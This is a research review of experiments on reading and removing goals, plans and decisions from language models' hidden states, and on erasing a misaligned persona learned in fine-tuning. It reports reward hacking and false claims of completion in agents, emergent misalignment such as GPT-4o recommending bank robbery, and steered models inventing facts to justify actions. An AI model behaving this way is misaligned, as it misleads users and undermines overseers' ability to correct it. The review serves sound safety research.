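The model gets a square grid as text, with one token per cell and letters marking its position and the goal. It reasons briefly in writing and then moves up, down, left or right. Arghal and colleagues let the model try each of 300 grids ten times. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from open rooms to mazes. The researchers used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes, so they could check whether each move was optimal.

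The model made optimal moves 97.3 percent of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7 percent in the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions. It could also handle a subgoal, since when a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every attempt.

When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The prompt included an explanation of what keys do but no instruction to collect one for its own sake. This tendency presumably comes from associations learned in training, so an edit that removed the assigned goal might not remove the tendency.

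The task is a weak test of lasting goals, because every prompt shows the goal and the current position. Arghal and colleagues chose this design partly to keep memory out of the experiment. They had also tried a version in which fog hid distant cells, so that remembering earlier moves would have helped. In that version, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model of late 2025, both backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends. The written reasoning rarely mentioned past moves. Arghal and colleagues left this version for later work.

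### Reading the map

The researchers took hidden states at layers 7, 15 and 23 from three tokens that the chat format places between the prompt and the reply, and from the same kind of tokens after the written reasoning. They attached the coordinates of one cell to each state, and a probe predicted whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produced a map.

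A small neural network labelled about 70 percent of cells correctly. It labelled the goal's cell correctly in 83 to 99 percent of cases, depending on grid size, but it gave many neighbouring cells the same label. According to the poster by Arghal and colleagues, only 7 percent of the cells labelled as the goal in the largest grids were the goal. The cell rated most likely to be the goal was correct in 80 percent of the smallest grids and 20 percent of the largest. Its average distance from the goal was 0.8 steps in the smallest grids and 2.3 in the largest.

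Linear probes did much worse. The paper reports their average accuracy as 39.1 percent, but the poster gives that figure for the largest grids only, and 20 to 32 percent for the others. Arghal and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. If so, linear erasure methods such as LEACE might not remove the goal's position.

However, the comparison is unfair to the linear probe. For a hidden state h and a cell at (x, y), it gives each kind of cell a score of

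w·h + ux + vy + b.

The state and the coordinates contribute separately to this sum, so the score cannot directly measure whether the cell matches a location stored in h. Suppose one entry of h were g, the goal's column. A score that is highest at that column needs a term like −(x − g)², which contains the product xg, and the sum has no such product. The linear probe could therefore do badly even if the model stored the goal's coordinates in the simplest linear form. A better test would be to predict those coordinates from h alone.

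The paper does include a similar test for the distance to the goal, in which neither kind of probe was clearly better. The linear probe explained more of the variance (42 percent before reasoning and 47 percent after, versus 40 and 36 percent for the neural network), but its average error was larger (3.4 steps before reasoning and 3.1 after, versus 3.2 and 2.7).

### Decoding the next ten moves

To look for a route, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict up to ten of the model's next moves from the same three tokens. The transformer output all the moves at once so that it could not construct a plausible route from its own first prediction. Most routes were shorter than ten moves, and they averaged 4.93.

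| Moves predicted correctly from the start | From states before reasoning | From states after reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 40.3% | 53.9% | 25% |
| First four moves | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| First five moves | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

Beyond about eight moves, both decoders were almost always wrong.

The written reasoning makes the next move easier to read and the later ones harder. Judging by the figures for one and four moves, once the first move is right, each of the next three is right about 69 percent of the time before reasoning and 55 percent after it. The share of map cells that are correct also falls, from 75 to 60 percent. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from the wider layout towards choosing the next action, which is all the model has to output before it sees the grid again.

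Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes are not random. Suppose 60 percent of moves repeat the previous one. A decoder that ignored the hidden states and always guessed the same direction four times would be right about 0.25 × 0.6³ = 5.4 percent of the time, more than ten times the random rate. Training a decoder on hidden states shuffled between grids would show how much of the 13 percent comes from the hidden states.

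The decoder's 53.9 percent accuracy after reasoning is also surprisingly low, since the model's move is almost certain by that point, as Arghal and colleagues note. Much of the information that determines the move must be in a form the decoder can't read or outside the three tokens it reads, such as in the written reasoning.

### Moving the goal or the agent

Arghal and colleagues patched hidden states between pairs of 7×7 grids to test whether the model uses the information the probes found. The grids in each pair differed in the position of either the agent or the goal. The researchers kept only pairs in which no move was optimal in both grids and the unpatched model chose an optimal move in each. A patch that made the model act as if it had been given the other grid would therefore change its move.

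They copied hidden states at four sets of tokens:

- all the tokens of the grid
- only the cells that differed
- the tokens just before the written reasoning
- the tokens just after it

The probes had used the last two sets. The researchers patched layer 7, 15 or 23, or all layers at once, and copied in both directions between the grids.

The single-layer patches did not change the move in any of 456 runs, whereas patching all layers always changed it. In a control using pairs with the same best move, the move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

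These runs probably come from few grids. Four sets of tokens, three layers and two directions make 24 combinations, so 456 runs would correspond to 19 pairs of grids, and the 144 control runs to six. The control adds little to the single-layer result, because the single-layer patches didn't change the move even when it should have changed.

### Why the single-layer patches failed

Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information behind the move is spread over layers, so a probe can read it but an edit to one layer can't easily steer it. The success of the all-layer patches seems to be weak support for this, because in the main text they tie that success to the grid tokens and the token just before the action, where it was close to guaranteed.

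Patching every layer succeeds both at the grid tokens and at the token just before the action, but neither result shows how the model stores its goal. Later tokens get information about the grid only through the grid tokens' keys and values, so replacing these at every layer with those from the other grid's run has almost the same effect as changing the prompt. At the token just before the action, patching every layer includes the last one, which directly determines the next word.

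Some of the single-layer patches could not have succeeded. GPT-OSS-20B has 24 layers, so if the numbering starts at zero, layer 23 is the last, and no attention layer follows it to carry a patch to later tokens. A layer-23 patch at the grid or before the reasoning therefore can't reach the place where the model chooses its move. If the runs were evenly divided, 114 of the 456 used such a patch.

The earliest layer the researchers patched was layer 7, and the layers before it could already have copied the original goal from the grid to later tokens. Ma and Rui's successful patches at the rhyme word were mostly in the first three layers. Patching the grid that early might also change the move, but this would again be nearly the same as changing the prompt.

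The researchers also recorded only whether the move changed. Suppose a patch cuts the chosen move's lead over its only rival from 8 logits to 2. The move's probability falls from 99.97 to 88 percent. That is a large effect, but the model will usually still make the same move. Measuring the change in logits would show whether the patches had no effect or one too small to change the move.

There are also three rival explanations for the failures, and they have different consequences for anyone who wants to remove a goal.

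The model may not use the information that the probes decode, as with the rhyme at the line break in Llama-3.1-70B. If it acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit that map at least as well as they fit the true grid. But in the smallest grids, 90.1 percent of moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 97.3 percent on the true one. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the decoded positions are blurred. They also found that 37 to 88 percent of the model's wrong moves, depending on the density of walls, would have been right on the decoded map, so the map does seem related to the model's behavior. Either way, unused information can't explain the failures at the grid tokens, because those tokens are the model's only original source for the goal's position.

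The most likely explanation for the results of patching around the reasoning is that other tokens supplied the original goal. The grid was still in the prompt with its cache entries unchanged, so the model could retrieve the goal again. For the patches after the reasoning, the text may also have already named the move. Other tokens could also have supplied the original goal when the researchers patched all grid tokens at layer 7 or 15, because the tokens after the grid keep whatever they copied from it in the layers below the patch.

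Later layers may also have undone the edit. If new probes on those layers detected the old goal again, researchers could repeat the patch while blocking attention to the original grid. If the old goal no longer reappeared, the model had been recovering it from the grid. Otherwise, other tokens or later layers must have restored it.

The successful patches replaced the position of the goal or the agent, and the model still chose a move. None of the patches removed a goal. Editing the grid tokens at every layer would not be a useful way to remove a goal that the prompt states, since deleting it from the prompt would be simpler. Such edits would be more useful for goals that the prompt does not state, but this experiment did not test any.

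### Alternative routes

Even if researchers could delete a route from the hidden states, the agent might take another. If the goal is three cells to the right and three cells down in an open grid, there are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 shortest routes.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) examined how far ahead models plan and whether they also represent valid answers that they don't give. They trained small models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on several tasks. Because hidden states are too large and detailed to compare directly, the researchers trained a network to compress a block of them into one code from a fixed list. One code summarised the prompt's hidden states in all layers but the last, and another summarised the last-layer state from which the model chooses a particular later token.

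They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated the mutual information between them:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))].

This value is zero if the two codes are independent, and one bit if each code has two equally likely values and one always determines the other. When the value stays high for tokens far ahead, the states computed for the prompt contain information about distant decisions, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues interpret as a longer planning horizon. They compare values only within a task, because compression discards information and the size of the list limits the value.

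The horizon depended on the task. When the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information ten tokens ahead was about a fifth of its value for the next token. In the other task, the prompt listed a network's connections in random order, and the model had to write a path of four or six points from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Here the information did not fall steadily with distance. For the shorter paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, although the model writes the first one earlier. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may be working backwards from the goal.

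High mutual information doesn't prove that the model computed the route in advance. Later tokens also attend to the prompt, so the codes would be related even if the model computed each point only when it was needed. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information is not a direct measure of planning.

To study alternatives, they used networks with two valid paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate points. When the model had written one valid path, they measured how much information the prompt's code contained about the other valid path and about the decoy. They tested models trained as usual to predict the next token, and models trained to predict several tokens at once.

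| Path length | Training | Information about the unused valid path, relative to the decoy | Paths solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points | Next token | 7.60 times | 92% |
| Four points | Several tokens | 6.29 times | 88% |
| Six points | Next token | 1.45 times | 60% |
| Six points | Several tokens | 1.82 times | 85% |

In all four cases, the code contained more information about the unused valid path than about the decoy. An edit that deleted only the chosen path could therefore leave another one available. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, "habit" was still available. To stop the model from reaching the goal, researchers would have to find every alternative path or remove something all the paths depend on, such as the goal itself. However, mutual information measures only association, so it doesn't establish whether the model would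 switch to the second path.

For both path lengths, the more accurate model also had the higher ratio. If this pattern holds more widely, better planners may be harder to stop by deleting one plan. But the evidence is only two comparisons, and for the shorter paths the accuracy difference was within the variation between training runs.

The same method also suggests where an edit would have to reach. In a model trained on ordinary web text, the most recent tokens and the last layers shared the most information with the next choice, but earlier tokens and lower layers still shared a measurable amount. Editing only the most recent tokens and the last layers would leave that other information untouched.

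### From ten moves to tasks of many hours

These plans are short compared with the work that agents now do. The rhymes in Ma and Rui's couplets came about eight tokens after the line break, the paths had at most six points, and the grid decoder covered ten moves. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, uses much longer tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, with length measured by the time a human expert needs.

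In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

METR's newer assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that are more open-ended or would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did less well on tasks that required judgement. When they had to design new evaluations for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

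A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, and there is no fixed way to convert hours of human work into tokens or moves. But long tasks do require an agent to retain information. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a long task. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only if one knows what has already been tried. The agent has to keep that information somewhere, though it can use its written record. In the grid world, each prompt contained everything the model needed for its next move.

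No published experiment seems to have edited an agent's hidden states throughout a task of this length and tested whether it lost its goal or long-range plan. The closest studies edit agents for other purposes. In *Neural Procedural Memory*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026) compare an agent's past experiences to extract steering vectors for useful skills, then add these vectors to guide it through new tasks. They want the agent to retain a procedure, so their method adds persistent information rather than removing it.

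*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) comes closer to removing an unwanted aim. It studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its work is scored instead of doing the task properly. The researchers steer the agent away from a reward-hacking direction while it generates text, either all the time or only when a warning score passes a threshold. They then check how often the agent exploits the scoring or falsely claims to have finished, and whether it still completes the task. They describe the edit as a way to probe the agent's behaviour, "not as a complete mitigation".

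Success over a few moves would be weak evidence that an edit works on a long task, because the agent has many more chances to retrieve its goal. Suppose an edit has a 99 percent chance of preventing retrieval at each step, independent of the other steps. It would then have about a 90 percent chance of working throughout 10 steps, but only about a 0.004 percent chance of working throughout 1,000. Real steps are not independent, so an edit that works at first may keep working for longer than this calculation suggests. But if the agent writes the goal into its notes, a single failure could be enough for it to keep the goal.

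## Steering a decision made before written reasoning begins

A reasoning model can recover a goal even within a single reply, because it writes hundreds of words before it acts and can read all of them. But if it settles on an action before it starts writing, changing that decision might be enough to change what it does. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such a decision and tried to reverse it.

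### Reading the decision early

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied the decision whether to call a tool (an outside function such as a weather lookup) in two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response may be a tool call, a direct answer, a request for missing information or a statement that the tools can't help. The other benchmark, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that a tool can fulfil with requests that no available tool fits.

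The researchers let the models reason and act, then trained linear probes to predict from a single hidden state whether the model would call a tool. Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

They read the decision again at later points. The probes did clearly worse about 5 percent of the way through the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end. The decision read before the reasoning matched the one read at the end in over 80 percent of cases.

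Predicting the action early doesn't prove that the model has already chosen it. The prompt largely determines the right action, so a probe that only detected whether a listed tool fits the request would also score well. Jalal-Kamali's probe for derailing had a similar weakness. A stricter test would use only the cases where the model chose the wrong action and check whether the probe predicted that action.

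*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that whether a model decides early depends on the task. The study probed five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters just before the models reasoned about yes-or-no questions. The probes scored above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped the models most. When a problem needs several steps, the model probably makes much of its decision while writing, so an edit made beforehand would come too early.

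### Reversing the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues derived a steering vector for tool calls from the pre-reasoning states. They added or subtracted multiples of this vector at one layer, both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. For each combination of model, benchmark and direction, they used 100 new examples in which the unedited model had made the opposite choice. At the greatest strength, the edit reversed the following shares of decisions:

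| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call injected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a vector for true and false answers in an unrelated logic task. It reversed no decisions in any model or benchmark, so the effect was specific to the tool-call direction. Cox and colleagues instead used random vectors of the same length as their steering vectors, and these did change some answers. As the strength increased, the random vectors changed up to about half of the answers, the rate expected from guessing, but the steering vectors always changed more. In a reasoning model, neither kind of vector changed many answers.

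On When2Call, injection reversed 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's decisions with written reasoning switched on, but only 29 percent with it off. This may be because reasoning gives the injection hundreds more tokens to affect, and the model then reads the altered text.

These reversals don't show that the state before the reasoning controlled the action, because the edit ran throughout and could have changed the reasoning or the final choice directly. Cox and colleagues steered only the tokens after the prompt, so the state from which they had read the early answer stayed the same. The final answer often changed anyway, so a decision that can be read before the reasoning begins can still be changed afterward.

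In both studies, the edited models still made a decision. The edits changed its content, much as "rabbit" became "habit" in Haiku's couplet.

### How the reasoning responds

Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the edited reasoning with the original and sorted each pair into one of six categories. They agreed on 62% to 93% of the pairs. Judges choosing uniformly at random would agree on about 1 in 6, far below the observed rate. Esakkiraja and colleagues give the chance rate as 1 in 36, but that is the chance that both judges pick one particular category.

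Across both models and benchmarks, the judges agreed on 161 cases in which injection produced a tool call. In 108, the model made up facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. In another 48, it mentioned a good reason not to call the tool and then dismissed it. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool was a volume control. Without injection, the model wrote that it couldn't play music, but with injection it mentioned the same problem and still set the volume to 100.

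Suppression led to more visible conflict in the model's written reasoning. Of the 88 reversed decisions, the reasoning hedged at length or wavered in 61 and argued smoothly for the new action in 23. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the edited Qwen3-4B treated the lack of a named state as a problem and reasoned its way to skipping a search it would normally have run.

When the edit failed to change the decision, the model seldom showed visible resistance. Of 353 such cases, the judges saw no meaningful change in 239 and longer deliberation in 104. The edit may have been too weak in most of the 353 cases.

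The task partly explains why the edited models so often made things up after injection. The researchers injected tool calls where the unedited model had made none, and justifying such a call often requires a made-up setting or a poor excuse. The judges also knew which way the researchers had steered. Still, Cox and colleagues saw the same pattern in ordinary questions. One edited model justified its new answer by calling the footballer Lionel Messi a basketball player. Others gave true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

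### When the edit stops after one token

Esakkiraja and colleagues did not test suppressing the tool call only at the last token of the prompt and then letting the model run normally, so any prediction of the result is an inference from the architecture.

The cached entries for the user's request and the list of tools would be unchanged, so the model could recompute the decision from them at the first reasoning token. If it then wrote "I should call the weather function", it could also attend to that sentence when generating each later token.

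The temporary drop in the probes' accuracy fits this account, since a model that can retrieve a decision later doesn't need to keep it active at every token. The drop could also occur because hidden states in the middle of a sentence mainly represent the next few words.

A single edit can nevertheless have lasting effects. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the final prompt token, or a short run of tokens starting there, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Across five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token. In one example, the edited model began its reply with "Sorry" and, without further steering, refused a request for drug synthesis instructions. The brief edits also influenced how models formatted their final answers after reasoning. Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the altered hidden states or the altered text carried the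 effect forward.

In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) separated these two routes for a different edit. Qwen3-1.7B often interrupts its mathematical reasoning with paragraphs that begin with words like "Wait". Vitenko added a vector at paragraph breaks that made the model continue the solution instead. He then took 789 answers generated with the edit and ran the same text through the model twice, once with the edit and once without.

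The edit typically made the word immediately after an edited break hundreds of times more probable. It could affect all other tokens only through the cache. For those tokens, the median ratio between the probabilities with and without the edit was 1.00, and 99.1 percent of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. The other 0.9 percent is about 22 tokens per answer, so the cache may occasionally have changed the course of the reasoning. But most of the lasting effect must have come from the words that the edit changed.

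This result covers one small model and one direction, and the choice to start a paragraph with "Wait" is very local. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found an effect that could travel only through the cache, but they had edited a whole exchange of a conversation. The most plausible reading of the three studies is that an edit at one token lasts mainly if it changes what the model writes next. If the model opens with the same words it would have written without the edit, it can probably still recover the original goal from the prompt.

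Changing the written reasoning can also reverse an early decision, without any edit to hidden states. Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning with a flawed version that supported the opposite answer. On questions about anachronisms, all five models changed more than half of their answers, although the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly beforehand.

A model may even return to its task while an edit is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain a topic while steering it towards an unrelated one at every token it wrote. When they asked about probability and steered towards body positions, the model wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

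Such restarts improved the answer in 3.8 percent of 4,877 steered replies. The model never restarted in 7,892 unsteered replies. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered model did, so noticing the problem seems to depend largely on reading the text. Once the model had returned to the topic, its own recent words accounted for only about half of the improvement. The task in the prompt is one obvious source for the rest, but McKenzie and colleagues did not block the model's access to it. They also added a distraction without removing the task, so their experiment shows that a model can recover from distraction, but not that it can recover an erased goal.

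Researchers can make an edit more durable by placing it in the key-value cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a method that changes a chosen token's keys and values once at each layer, after the model has read the prompt. Any other tokens that state the goal would keep their original entries.

None of these experiments removed a decision at one token, stopped editing, and then probed for the same decision later in the reasoning. That test would show directly whether the model rebuilds the decision, particularly if some runs also blocked the model's access to the prompt.

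### Representations that form during reasoning

Some of the representations a plan depends on form only after reasoning begins. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo et al., 2026) studies how they form in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, using a puzzle in which the model must rearrange blocks by picking them up, putting them down, stacking them and unstacking them. The obfuscated version replaces the names of these actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up", and the prompt defines each action only by the conditions it needs and the changes it causes.

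QwQ-32B solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 35 percent of the obfuscated ones, writing about 16,000 tokens on average for each obfuscated puzzle. The researchers created 14 more sets of replacement words and averaged the hidden states at each action word at different points in the reasoning. They then subtracted the mean of all four actions from each action's average, leaving what distinguished that action from the others.

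Early in its reasoning, QwQ-32B represented "attack" very differently from the words for picking up a block in the other versions of the puzzle. These representations then became more similar, levelling off after about 7,000 tokens. By then, the model represented an action more by its role in the puzzle than by the usual meaning of its name. The base model from which QwQ-32B was trained showed nearly the same change when it read QwQ-32B's reasoning. Reading the text therefore seems to cause much of the change, and reasoning training seems mainly to lead a model to write enough of it.

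To test whether these representations help, the researchers took them from successful solutions at 7,000 tokens and mixed them into the action words of new attempts between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. At the best layers, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points. One version improved from 33 to 44 percent, but that was the best result from four layers. Three of the eight average gains were statistically significant, but none would remain so after a standard correction for eight tests.

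Subtracting the representations between tokens 2,000 and 4,000 lowered accuracy by 2.3 or 2.9 points more, depending on the layers edited, than subtracting the same vectors matched to the wrong actions. This is modest evidence that the model uses the representations. A small drop would also be expected if the model could repair the damage, since an average attempt continued for another 12,000 tokens after the edit ended. In a related experiment, the model kept reasonable accuracy even when the researchers replaced the states for all the actions with a single vector. Either the model rebuilt the distinctions from the rules in the prompt and its own notes, or it depended less on these states than the researchers supposed. They didn't probe the representations again after the edits, so the results can't show which explanation is correct.

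A technical problem caused one form of rebuilding. When the researchers' software recomputed part of the cache, it did so without the edit, which restored the original representations.

### Models that carry a vector forward

In all these models, a researcher who wants to remove a goal has to search for it in the cache and the text. Some newer designs also pass a vector directly from one step to the next, and that vector has a known location.

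In the design by Aviss, each layer blends in its own output from the previous token:

h̃ₜ = (1 − α) h̃⁰ₜ + α · norm(Cₜ₋₁)

Here h̃⁰ₜ is the state after attention, Cₜ₋₁ is the stored output, and α is a set of learned weights. After training, these weights were between 0.024 and 0.035, so each layer takes roughly 3 percent of the mixture from the previous token. A researcher could easily set C to zero at every layer, but the model could still recover a goal from its ordinary key-value cache.

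Aviss compares this design with two others. Coconut has a separate phase of silent reasoning, in which the final hidden state at one step becomes the input to the next. Once the model starts writing its answer, it no longer carries that state forward. Mamba replaces attention with a state that it updates at every token. If a model has only such layers, an edit to the state should reach everything the model has retained, because it has no cache of earlier tokens. This is also an inference from the architecture, and a goal in the text could return if the model reread the text.

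Chadha (2026), in *When to Re-Plan*, built a model with a vector that explicitly serves as a subgoal. The model extends the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small recurrent network that solves puzzles about coloured grids. It reads a grid as a sequence of symbols and, unlike a standard language model, reasons entirely in hidden states, without writing any text.

The network has a slow state, which acts as a manager, and a fast state, which does the detailed work. Every P steps, the model computes a subgoal from the slow state z:

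g = Wz / ‖Wz‖

For the next P steps, it adds a learned projection of g to the input of the fast state. Training also rewards the fast state for moving in the direction of g. The subgoal therefore has a known location, start and end, which no one has found for a goal in an ordinary transformer.

Chadha varied P, the number of steps each subgoal is held, and measured the training loss, where lower is better. The loss was 1.640 without subgoals, 1.674 with a new subgoal at every step, and 1.638 with one every two steps. Holding each subgoal for three steps gave the lowest loss, 1.544, and the loss stayed at or below 1.590 for longer periods up to eight steps. Chadha concludes that a subgoal has to last for several steps before it can organise the computation, and that replacing it too soon does more harm than keeping it too long.

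The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Over five training runs with P = 3, the average loss was 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045, so the loss of 1.544 came from a better-than-average run. The average is only one standard deviation better than the loss of the model without subgoals, for which Chadha reports no repeated runs. On a separate set of puzzles, subgoals lowered the loss only from 2.316 to 2.308.

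If the finding holds, making a subgoal last for less time could impair planning even if nobody knows what the subgoal means. But Chadha trained a separate model for each value of P and did not interrupt subgoals in a model that was already trained. Deleting g might also have only a brief effect, because the slow state that produced it would remain. With P = 3, the model would compute a new subgoal from that state within three steps, which could well be the same as the deleted one.

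## Removing or preventing a harmful persona learned in fine-tuning

Chadha's network could probably recreate a deleted subgoal from the state that had produced it. Similarly, a language model's weights can recreate a learned tendency in every new conversation. Researchers can counter a harmful tendency by editing the hidden states each time the model runs, or prevent it by editing them during training so that the weights don't store it.

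Researchers have tried both removal and prevention on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48.

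*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, money and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o gave suggestions such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made reasoning models misaligned.

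### A lasting disposition without a plan

Only the weights can carry this behaviour into a new conversation, because a question about making money contains nothing from the car advice. The disposition resembles a goal because it lasts and affects answers on many topics.

Harmful behaviour learned in fine-tuning need not involve a plan. A model can recommend a bank robbery without representing an outcome it is working towards or the steps for getting there. Most tests of this behaviour ask for a single reply to an open question, so they measure the character the model plays, which researchers call a persona.

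### Removing the persona from a running model

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that carries the misaligned disposition by taking the difference between a misaligned model's average hidden states over its misaligned answers and over its aligned ones. Nadaf reports that projecting this direction out at every layer cut the share of misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 percent. Removing it at layer 24 alone left 4 percent, perhaps because other layers write the same direction. Projecting out the same direction also removed 90 and 78 percent of the misalignment in models fine-tuned on other data.

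Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer:

1. They ran GPT-4o and its misaligned versions on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had raised their average activation.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of 1,000 candidates and kept the ten that made it most misaligned while leaving at least 90 percent of its answers coherent.
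3. They subtracted the same features in the misaligned models to see whether their behaviour improved.

Wang and colleagues named the feature with the strongest effect "toxic persona" because it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in models trained on different kinds of bad data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering single features raised misalignment rates in aligned models to as much as 62 percent and brought misaligned models close to their original rates.

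No single feature accounts for all the bad behaviour. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, which a sarcasm feature did increase. None of the ten features produced the same mix of behaviours as any of the fine-tuned models. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open models and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways. An edit could therefore lower the overall rate but leave one kind of misbehaviour unchanged.

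*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an experiment on a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on risky financial advice. The experiment used a vector from the original model to steer this version towards honesty. On an honesty test, the steered model scored 75 or 79 percent, depending on the method, compared with 56 percent for the original. But it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time.

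The table compares these edits with an experiment on Olmo-3.1-32B from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The studies used different questions and judges, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Model and edit | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues' model, own direction removed at every layer | 17% | 0.25% |
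| The same model, direction removed at one layer | 17% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered towards honesty by two methods | 40.7% | 24.2% and 20.8% |
| Olmo trained on bad medical advice, own direction removed | 4.48% | 1.30% |
| The same Olmo model, direction from an insecure-code version removed | 4.48% | 15.28% |

In the last row, an edit meant to remove misalignment more than tripled it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as computer code alone reduced the similarity to the original medical direction to 0.46.

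Soligo and colleagues had found similarities above 0.8 in most layers, but all the datasets that Li and colleagues re-examined from that line of work consisted of advice. A direction that transfers between kinds of advice may not work on code. It is less clear why removing an almost perpendicular direction should make a model worse. Removing random directions from the same model would show whether only the insecure-code direction has this effect.

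Nadaf tried to find the persona without a misaligned model. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Since the text was identical, the difference between the hidden states reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. The differences for medicine, finance, sports and code lay in largely overlapping four-dimensional subspaces.

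Adding this persona subspace to the original model caused up to 45.4 percent of its answers to be misaligned. But removing it from a model that had already learned the disposition eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment (95 percent interval, 17 to 52). This may be because Nadaf edited three layers, whereas Soligo and colleagues edited all of them. A subspace found in the original model may also miss some of what fine-tuning adds.

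### Changing the weights afterwards

These edits work only while they are switched on, so Nadaf also tried to remove the persona from the weights. One attempt removed the subspace from the matrices that write to the hidden state.

To test whether the weight edit had removed the disposition or only hidden it, Nadaf injected the persona again at increasing strengths. If the disposition were gone, the edited model should have needed a stronger injection than the unedited model to respond. Both responded at the same strength, and about 97 percent of the persona signal that Nadaf extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace the edit was meant to clear. Two other weight edits also failed. All three translated the subspace into weights in the same way, and Nadaf measured their effects using the probabilities of prepared answers rather than free text, so another edit might do better.

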